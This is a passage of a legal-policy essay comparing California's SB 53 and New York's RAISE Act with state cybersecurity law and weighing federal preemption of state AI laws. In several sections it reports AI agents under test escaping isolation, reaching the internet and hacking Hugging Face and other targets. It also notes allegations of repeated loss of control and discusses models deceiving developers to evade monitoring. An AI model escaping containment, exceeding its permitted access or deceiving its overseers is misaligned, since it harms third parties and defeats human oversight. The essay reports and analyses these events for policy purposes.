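The states had reason to be suspicious. In 2013 a leaked court order showed that a Verizon company was giving the NSA call records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law then used to justify the collection did not authorize it. Section 803 had left oversight of such programs to federal courts, Congress and the executive branch, which took years to correct this one. Excluding the states removed a possible check on the program, though a state utility commission is not necessarily the right body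 to investigate an intelligence program.

### Where the line falls

Section 803 did not stop states from regulating phone companies. In its report on the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that "states play an important role in regulating electronic communication service providers," but objected to states regulating those companies' relationship with the intelligence agencies. This suggests that states can regulate a company's own security but should not regulate its work for an intelligence agency.

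DFS's response to SolarWinds was on the permitted side of that line. DFS asked about companies' own defenses against Russian intelligence and did not ask about any work they were doing for the NSA, so its questions involved foreign spies but not American intelligence.

Vermont's inquiry is a harder case because a customer-protection agency could reasonably ask whether a privacy policy is true. In October 2007, after Walker's first ruling, the state's Public Service Board narrowed its investigation to whether the phone companies' privacy policies honestly described how they shared customers' data with the authorities, and whether Verizon had misled the state. Vermont told the court that it had excluded any inquiry into disclosures to the NSA.

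The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped this inquiry too. The states had asked it to consider each question separately and block only those that section 803 covered. Judge Walker refused because the inquiries had all begun as attempts to learn about cooperation with the NSA, so their purpose mattered as well as the wording of their questions. But he added that a state could ask the same harmless questions in a new investigation that did not arise from barred allegations.

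This is a sensible way to stop a state from doing indirectly what Congress has forbidden. It also makes the limit on state investigations harder to apply, because investigators can have more than one purpose, and a state that starts with an improper one may be barred from asking legitimate questions as well as improper ones.

A security purpose doesn't exempt a state from section 803. In 2024 the federal government disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and copied some information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders. Suppose a state attorney general investigates one of these companies for poor security. Questions about whether it patched its routers, required multi-factor authentication and noticed the intruders promptly would concern the company's own defenses. But section 803 bars the state from compelling the company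 to say which intelligence agencies had requested which customers' calls.

A competent investigator would want to ask who had access to the compromised system, but a complete list of accounts might reveal an intelligence agency's connection to it. The attorney general could ask how many accounts there were and how the company protected them, but leave out the names of federal users. If the names proved essential, a federal official would need to see the request before the company answered. The company should not decide alone what to withhold, because it would be tempted to call an embarrassing security failure a secret.

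## What the California and New York frontier AI laws take from cybersecurity law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to a state agency. Much of this resembles cybersecurity law. New York uses the same 72-hour deadline as Part 500, both states keep incident reports out of public records, and both may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own. DFS's examiners found six break-ins that Rocket Mortgage had not reported, but neither AI law expressly lets state examiners inspect an AI company.

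New York's law resembles California's because New York gave up a stricter bill. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the original bill's penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She complained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, copy many passages of California's SB 53 word for word.

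### The rules side by side

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with Part 500 and a typical breach law. In the New York column, "same" means the same as the California column.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Part 500 | Typical breach law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
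| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that need a DFS license or charter | Almost any business that holds residents' personal data |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | License or charter | None |
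| Safety or security plan | Published framework; the company chooses its safeguards | Same | Unpublished program with required controls | None in most states |
| What counts as an incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | Same | Likely material harm to operations, ransomware, or an event reportable to another government body | An outsider obtains listed personal data |
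| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 30 to 60 days, or "without unreasonable delay" |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | No special rule | No special rule |
| Confidentiality of reports | Exempt from public-records law | Same | Exemptions in several state laws | Notices go to the people affected |
| Security exception | Company may redact what it publishes | Same | None for the 72-hour report | Police may delay a notice |
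| Equivalence clause for federal rules | Possible, for incident reports | Same, with a copy to DFS | None | Common for companies under federal financial or health rules |
| Funding | State budget | Fees on large developers | No fee in the rule | Usually no fee |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Negotiated with DFS, often in the millions | Vary by state |

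### What developers must publish

Both laws count the computing power used to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. A bank that uses a frontier model, or a startup that builds an app on one, is not a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

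Computing power is a rough measure of danger, since a developer could train a hazardous model with less of it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies before releasing the model or using it heavily in-house, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft, among other topics. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and their results.

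Part 500 also starts from a company's own assessment of its risks, but it requires specific protections such as multi-factor authentication. The AI laws list the topics a developer's framework must cover and let the developer choose the safeguards. Because a state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to promise little.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. DFS's experience partly supports this, since Part 500 also gave companies more discretion at first and became stricter later. But DFS could see what was going wrong because it examined companies and investigated breaches.

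The California and New York laws also leave out two of Part 500's checks. They do not require an executive to certify each year that the company complied, or large developers to get independent audits. Illinois, the third state with a frontier AI law, added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### A hack that SB 53 did not cover

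In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards turned off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents, which were supposed to stay isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, got onto the internet, and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

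California's SB 53 did not cover the first rogue AI hacks, according to Pho (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says that was a mistake.

The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident," which is the same in both states. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
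- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
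- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require injury or enormous damage, which rules out most hacks. The fourth comes closest to what happened in July, but a developer could argue that agents that use a channel their testers overlooked have not deceived anyone.

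Part 500 sets a much lower threshold for reporting than either AI law. A ransomware attack can meet it even if nobody is hurt, while an AI developer whose unreleased model breaks into another company may not have to report the break-in under the AI laws.

The definition also leaves a gap that matters to national security, because a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's weights unless the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. State breach laws similarly don't require a company to report the theft of a jet-engine design. New York's original bill would have covered the theft of weights, or a model acting on its own, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed both provisions.

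Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Cybersecurity law has nothing quite like this, since the yearly security report under Part 500 goes to the company's board. The quarterly summaries could reveal a dangerous model to the state before the model causes an incident, but their usefulness depends on what the developer chose to assess and how candidly it reported the results.

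### Deadlines and secrecy

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when the developer determines that one has occurred, as under Part 500, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, as under CIRCIA. The law does not specify which applies if the two times differ. The natural reading is whichever comes first, since otherwise a developer could delay its report by delaying its determination. If a developer discovered an incident at noon on March 1, 2027, it would have until noon on March 4 to report it to New York and until March 16 to report it to California.

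Under both laws, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The developer can choose an authority that suits the incident, so the warning could go to the FBI. This is sensible in an emergency, because an agency that can stop an attack needs to know before a state AI office does.

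Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. New York's exemption for the quarterly summaries appears to contain a copying error. It refers to summaries under section 1421 of the act, but section 1422 requires them. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature must have meant it, but DFS should ask for a correction before someone requests a summary.

Neither law has a provision for delaying disclosure, and confidential reports don't need one. Developers may redact published documents as necessary to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The developer decides when security justifies withholding information, whereas officials make that decision under breach laws and the SEC's rule. A developer that wants to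 hide an embarrassing test result could be tempted to call it sensitive.

CIRCIA limits the use of a report against the company that filed it, but neither state does. New York's law requires DFS to consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Developers who fear that their reports will be used against them could interpret the definition of an incident narrowly, and its wording gives them plenty of room to do so.

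Both laws avoid regulating the federal government's work. They exclude its lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Congress drew a similar line for phone companies after the NSA inquiries.

### Letting a federal report count

Both states may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent and is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. New York, unlike California under SB 53, requires developers that use this option to send DFS a copy of each federal report when they file it.

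The AI laws improve on cybersecurity law by letting the states accept a federal standard to avoid duplicate requirements. DFS and CISA have no such arrangement. The AI laws included this provision before any federal duty existed. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (May 2026) noted that there was no federal standard for the states to accept.

The federal standard can be a guidance document rather than a mandatory rule. A developer that opts into such guidance and then fails to follow it violates state law, so a state could enforce a standard that the federal government treats as voluntary.

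### Why New York chose its financial regulator

California's SB 53 directs incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the office would coordinate that response anyway. But it is not primarily a regulator. SB 53 gives it no general power to write rules, and only the attorney general can seek penalties.

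New York's original bill similarly sent reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The amendments moved the work to a new office inside DFS. AI developers have little in common with banks, so the reason for choosing DFS was probably its record under Part 500. Its staff have handled 72-hour reports since 2017, and its examiners are used to reading sensitive documents and keeping them confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that DFS may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has had in cybersecurity.

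But DFS will have weaker powers over AI developers than over banks and insurers. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and its contacts for government questions. This requirement resembles a license, but the act does not make developers pass a safety test in order to file. DFS can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million.

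National Law Review told developers in January 2026 to expect examinations as intense as those under Part 500. The final act gives that prediction little support because it never mentions examinations. DFS can impose penalties only over disclosure statements and fees. If a developer fails to report an incident or violates its own framework, DFS has to rely on the attorney general to sue.

DFS may be able to close some of this gap through rules. The act lets it adopt rules "as needed" and consider further reporting requirements, including what developers must report after an incident. DFS could probably require a detailed account of what went wrong and a copy of each framework. A rule that sent examiners into an AI lab would be easier to challenge in court because the legislature did not clearly authorize it.

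### The agencies so far

SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, but little public evidence shows how it is working. California does not appear to have published a count of incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized summaries of them starting January 1, 2027, and New York's first equivalent is due a year later. A low number in California's summary would be hard to interpret because the law's definition of an incident excludes so much.

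*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents, and must make sure it receives enough information about serious ones. The later careers of people who worked on the report illustrate the competition for staff. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

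On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director of New York's new DIGIT office (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) and its first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law. That background is good preparation for checking whether companies keep their promises, but DIGIT will also need people who can judge whether a test of an AI model's biological-weapons knowledge was done well.

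DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James chose Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit and that hiring had begun.

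New York is building two small teams weeks before the law takes effect. Fees on large developers will cover DIGIT's costs, which protects it from state budget cuts but won't give it experience. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that neither state's law explains how officials should analyze the reports they receive.

California may change its law before that question is answered. In September 2026, after the July hack and other incidents, Newsom ordered new AI safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, released on November 18, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident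 reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. These proposals would move California closer to Part 500.

### Could New York share its reports with other states?

Most states have no frontier AI law, so they will receive none of these reports, even though the harm from a dangerous model would not be confined to one state. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, and argues that this would require no new legislation.

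The RAISE Act seems to allow this. DFS may send incident reports and quarterly summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, after considering factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The passage does not limit these entities to New York agencies. DFS is also well suited to the role because, as a financial regulator, it already has experience exchanging confidential information with its counterparts elsewhere.

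The quarterly summaries would probably be the most useful documents to share, because incident reports may be very rare and will often arrive after the harm. Another state could learn from a summary that a developer was using a model with dangerous abilities internally, months before its release.

Sharing would also create problems. The RAISE Act exempts shared reports from New York's public-records law, but it can't change the records law of Ohio or Texas. DFS would have to check that each state could keep a report secret, or get a binding promise that it would. Each additional copy would also give a foreign intelligence service another place to steal a description of a model's weaknesses. The act requires DFS to take reasonable precautions to restrict access to reports on internal use, which would be harder with dozens of recipients.

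The act also does not stop a state that receives a report from using it against the developer. An attorney general elsewhere could start an investigation based on a summary the developer wrote for New York. Developers would expect this and might write blander summaries. DFS could require other states to agree not to use the reports for enforcement, a limit Congress placed on reports to CISA, but some attorneys general might refuse.

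New York might also be able to share more with California than California could clearly share in return. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies," but that last phrase probably means California's own agencies. The provision does not mention the quarterly summaries.

A limited version would avoid most of these difficulties. DFS could start with California and Illinois, which have their own frontier AI laws, and share only the facts another state needs to respond to a danger. It could then expand the sharing if the reports stayed secret. This would not save developers any work, because a report that DFS forwards does not satisfy a developer's duty to report to California.

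### Do the two laws align?

Phillips-Robins and Singer regard New York's law as good news for those who feared a patchwork of state laws. It shares California's main definitions, computing and revenue thresholds, and core transparency duties, so a developer can largely reuse its California framework in New York. Omaar replies in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, that "alignment is not the same as unity." Complying with one state's law does not satisfy the other's, so developers pay for two sets of filings about the same risks.

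They agree on most of the facts, so the dispute is about how much the differences matter.

The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's longer one matters little, because a developer can send both states the same report within 72 hours. New York's deadline may be stressful during an incident, but California's doesn't add to the stress.

New York's law adds registration and fees to what California requires. A privately held developer must list in its registration statement everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, which California doesn't require. But developers have to renew the statement only every two years unless something material changes, and the fees pay for a small office. Omaar says these costs divert money from safety research but doesn't estimate them. They are probably minor for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

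Omaar is right about duplicate filings. The equivalence clauses cover only incident reports, although Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that a developer could meet the state's transparency standard by complying with a federal one. Even if the federal government adopted a suitable standard, developers would still have to publish state frameworks and send quarterly summaries to two states.

On whistleblowers, the laws differ more than Omaar implies. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The final RAISE Act has neither provision, though Phillips-Robins and Singer think New York's general whistleblower law may already apply. The difference affects employees more than companies, which must already follow California's rule for their California staff.

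Omaar argues more broadly that each state is writing its current judgment into law before anyone knows what works. If 72 hours is the right reporting deadline, California's 15 days is inadequate, and if 15 days is enough, New York's 72-hour deadline is unnecessary. This criticism is too strict, because a difference between two states can help show which rule works better. It would help more if the states planned to compare results, which is difficult for outsiders because the reports are confidential.

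Developers seem comfortable with the current laws. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of California, New York and Illinois as a basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. CSIS also sees signs of an emerging consensus, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The White House disagrees, and one of its officials told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation.

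For now, Phillips-Robins and Singer have the better argument, since the two laws differ mainly in paperwork, but Omaar's criticism may become more accurate. State breach laws also began largely as copies of California's, and later amendments gave them different deadlines, definitions and exceptions. State AI laws have started to diverge in the same way. Illinois has added audits, DFS can add reporting duties by rule, and California is considering mandatory standards that New York does not have.

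The states could still remove the clearest duplication themselves. California could accept a copy of the incident report a developer sends to New York and lose nothing, because the two laws define incidents identically and New York's deadline is shorter. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to allow this, since the law's equivalence clause covers only federal rules.

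## Whether national security can close a subject to the states

In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating phone companies' help to the NSA. Export controls are also federal, so no state may decide which countries can buy advanced AI chips. National security can therefore close some subjects to the states. Some critics of state AI laws think it has already closed frontier AI to them, without any new statute. If they are right, the record of state cybersecurity regulation matters much less, because even a well-run state AI program would be unlawful.

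During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the federal government should regulate frontier models because AI is important to American competitiveness and national security. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, turns this kind of objection into a constitutional argument in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He made nearly the same case to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025).

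The argument has three premises. The first is that frontier AI bears on national security. The second is that matters bearing on national security belong to the federal government even when Congress has not acted. The third is that a state that regulates how developers train models ends up regulating for the whole country, because everyone uses the same models.

### A danger to the whole country

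Frazier's main example is biological weapons. AI has made them easier to build, and defenses have not kept up. He cites researchers from Georgia Tech and Yale who found that the technical countermeasures rest on unfounded assumptions and warned that synthetic pathogens might soon spread undetected. He concludes that regulation of frontier models lies "squarely and exclusively" with the national government.

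The danger is real and gives federal agencies good reason to act, but it does not explain why they should act "exclusively". The SolarWinds intrusion was a national-security matter, yet there is no sign that DFS's questions to New York companies hindered the FBI or the NSA. To justify excluding the states, Frazier needs to show that they would hinder federal agencies.

He writes that the defense against engineered pathogens cannot be "waylaid by state laws", but he does not name a law that would do this. A state rule that makes a developer publish how it tests for knowledge of biological weapons seems more likely to help federal officials, because they can read the document too. A state could do harm by forcing a developer to reveal which dangerous questions its model answers well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this narrow risk by letting developers redact what they publish. That limited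 exception is much like leaving the names of intelligence agencies out of a state's inquiry into a phone company.

A better version of this premise concerns expertise. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models for national-security risks and employs technical researchers. No state has anything similar. Lacking this expertise is a serious problem if the state has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because an unqualified official could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. It matters less if the state only collects reports, which DFS can pass on to federal agencies that understand them better.

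### When Congress has not acted

Frazier's legal argument rests mostly on his second premise, that the lack of a federal response to a national problem cannot invite or permit states to respond. As evidence, he cites the Articles of Confederation, the weak national charter that came before the Constitution. Under the Articles, states had their own rules on trade and currency, and New York charged fees to ships that passed through its waters. The founders wrote the Constitution partly to stop this.

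But the way the founders limited the states counts against Frazier's argument. Article I, Section 10 of the Constitution lists what states may not do. They may not coin money or make treaties, and without Congress's consent they may not tax ships by tonnage or keep troops in peacetime. The list covers Frazier's examples of currency and shipping fees, but nothing on it resembles a ban on regulating dangerous technology. For most other national problems, the founders gave Congress powers and made its laws supreme, which leaves states free to act until Congress does.

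Courts have also found some limits on states that the Constitution does not spell out, mainly over foreign affairs and interstate commerce. These limits give some support to the idea that national security can close a subject to the states, but they are narrower than a rule that would bar states from regulating important national subjects.

Such a rule would also have had bad results in cybersecurity. Wiener replied to Kwon that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data-privacy law. The same is true of state breach-notification laws, since Congress has never passed a general one. If congressional inaction had barred states from legislating, a retailer that lost its customers' Social Security numbers would usually have had no legal duty to tell them.

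Frazier could accept that consequence and say that AI is different. In his view, a bad state rule could delay improvements in medicine and education for everyone, and "progress delayed is progress denied". That is a reason for Congress to pass a law, and perhaps a good one, but it doesn't show that the Constitution already closes the subject to the states. Its strength also depends on how much state laws delay those improvements, which is the subject of the third premise.

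### One model for fifty states

A pig farmer can build one kind of pen for the California market and another for everyone else, but an AI developer can't easily train separate models for different states. Frazier estimates that training two frontier models, one for the San Francisco Bay Area and one for the rest of the country, would be a billion-dollar undertaking, and a single training run can last for months. If California regulated training, Texans would get a model built to California's rules, though they can't vote there. Frazier treats this loss of consent as a constitutional problem in its own right.

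Breach-notification laws do not answer this, because a company can send one letter to Californians and another to Texans. New York's Part 500 is a closer comparison. An insurer with a single computer network will usually secure all of it, so the state's rule on multi-factor authentication can inconvenience an employee in Ohio and protect a customer in Texas. Part 500 has had this kind of effect outside New York since 2017. But a rule on training might remove an ability that people in other states want a model to have, whereas an extra sign-in step takes nothing from the Texas customer.

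Frazier's scenario of fifty separate training runs is harder to accept. If California required a test for knowledge of biological weapons and New York required one for hacking skills, a developer could run both on the same model. A developer would need separate models only if states made contradictory demands, such as one requiring models to refuse certain virology questions and another prohibiting those refusals. The frontier AI laws in force contain no such contradiction.

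More importantly, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not regulate training in the way Frazier fears. A developer could publish its framework, follow it and report incidents without changing its model. SB 1047's safety duties, by contrast, would have applied before and during training. Frazier would let states "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts". He probably means disclosures about particular uses of AI, such as a lender telling applicants that software assessed them, because he wants states to protect people "at the point of use". But he excludes states because of the cost of retraining, and a duty to describe a model does not create that cost.

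The distinction may not last. California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state set safety standards itself and order shutdowns. Frazier's third premise is persuasive against rules like these. California's one good reply would be that it is regulating conduct inside its own borders, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. New York could make that argument far less often.

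A state can also apply older, general laws to AI development. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July hack of Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

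The suit tests Frazier's division between development and use. He would let states police deceptive practices, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without enough supervision. If a California judge ordered the company to change how it tests models, the order would affect users everywhere, more directly than SB 53 does. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

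### Foreign affairs

Courts have struck down state laws for interfering with foreign policy, and these cases give the exclusivity argument its best support.

In 1996 Massachusetts largely stopped its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, whose military rulers had a record of serious human-rights abuses. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and let the President tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal law preempted the state's. The President could not bargain by offering to lift sanctions if Massachusetts kept its own. The Court based its decision on the federal statute and did not decide whether Massachusetts would have lost without one.

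The Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had ordered insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. An insurer that refused could lose its California license. The President had made an agreement with Germany that favored settling such claims through an international commission. The Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with the President's policy, although no federal statute had displaced the state law and the agreement did not mention preemption.

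This case should worry defenders of state AI laws. California's insurance law was a disclosure rule, like SB 53, and the state could enforce it through licensing, as with Part 500. Distinguishing rules on disclosure from rules on training would not have protected it. The Court struck the law down because it obstructed a particular foreign policy. If the President agreed with China that both countries would keep certain tests of frontier models secret, a state duty to publish the results might be preempted, even if Congress never voted on the agreement. A general wish for American leadership in AI, however, is much less specific than the policy in *Garamendi*.

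Montana's ban on TikTok shows how a state can lose in court by making a foreign country its target. In 2023 the state banned the Chinese-owned video app, with fines of $10,000 a day for TikTok and for app stores that offered it. Donald Molloy, a federal judge, blocked the ban before it took effect, finding that it probably violated free speech and intruded on federal power over foreign affairs. The legislature had written its fear of Chinese spying into the law, and a federal committee that reviews the security risks of foreign investment was already examining TikTok. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the free-speech problem alone might have been enough to block the ban.

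State cybersecurity rules like Part 500 have avoided this kind of trouble partly because they require the same defenses against foreign and domestic hackers. Part 500 also applies to banks and insurers, which states have long regulated, and its aim of keeping their networks secure is also federal policy. Another reason is that companies accused of violating Part 500 have generally settled, and none appears to have asked a court to strike the rule down on foreign-affairs grounds.

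SB 53 and the RAISE Act share the first of these advantages because they do not single out a country. They have less of the second, because states have long protected residents from death and injury but have not traditionally supervised AI developers.

### Nuclear plants and pork

Nuclear power is the clearest example of a dangerous technology whose safety only the federal government may regulate. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court let California delay new plants for economic reasons but said that a state could not stop a plant out of fear of radiation.

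A similar division for AI would invalidate the frontier AI laws. SB 53's stated purpose is to prevent catastrophes, so California could hardly defend it as an economic measure. But the division in nuclear power came from Congress, which passed a detailed statute and created an agency to carry it out. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the industry and keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so a court has no comparable scheme from which to infer that states may not regulate them.

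Even federal control of nuclear safety did not displace all state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law to the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium. A federal takeover of AI safety might likewise allow some lawsuits under general state law, unless Congress ruled them out.

The commerce cases are closer to Frazier's third premise. Courts read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as limiting the states even when Congress has not legislated. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that barred the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. California buys almost all its pork from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

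All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. The Court also rejected, by five votes to four, their argument that the law's burdens on commerce clearly outweighed its benefits, but the majority disagreed about why.

Frazier reads the decision narrowly. He says the pork law did not force farmers to change their whole production process or alter the product. In his testimony, he argues that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained for one state will differ from a model trained for another. The distinction is fair, but it does not bring back the broad rule that the Court rejected. He would have to show that the burdens of a particular AI law clearly outweigh its benefits.

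A challenge to a strict rule on training might succeed. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, six justices preserved the balancing test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. A law that forced a developer to retrain a billion-dollar model would impose a larger one. SB 53 would be much harder to challenge, since its main costs are the documents and reports it requires from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Breach notice laws should be even harder to challenge, because a company can adapt its notices to each state.

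### The executive branch's campaign

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes the order's aim as a uniform, minimally burdensome framework that would sustain American leadership in AI.

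An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but the suit still needs a legal basis. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, compares the order with federal control of airlines and car emissions, which Congress established by statute. The task force can only bring lawsuits and coordinate work within the executive branch, and its creation displaced no state law. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how limited the President's own power can be. The Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas reconsider a death sentence, even though the President wanted to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

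The first target was Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as lending and hiring. It was the only state law that the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case later that month. In the department's press release, an official said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". But the legal claim that the Justice Department (2026) described was about equal protection and did not depend on national security. The department objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

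The court never decided the question. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Then, on May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notices. Federal pressure may have contributed, but it was not the only reason. Polis had reservations about the original law from the start and had called a special session in 2025 to amend it.

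In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and a judge may interpret the law differently.

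As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The argument used in Colorado would not apply to either law, since neither concerns discrimination. Free speech may be a stronger basis for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content, and an AI developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework also forces it to speak. A win on free speech grounds would badly weaken state transparency laws, but it would not establish that national security is reserved to the federal government, and it could also endanger a similar federal law.

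### The bills in Congress

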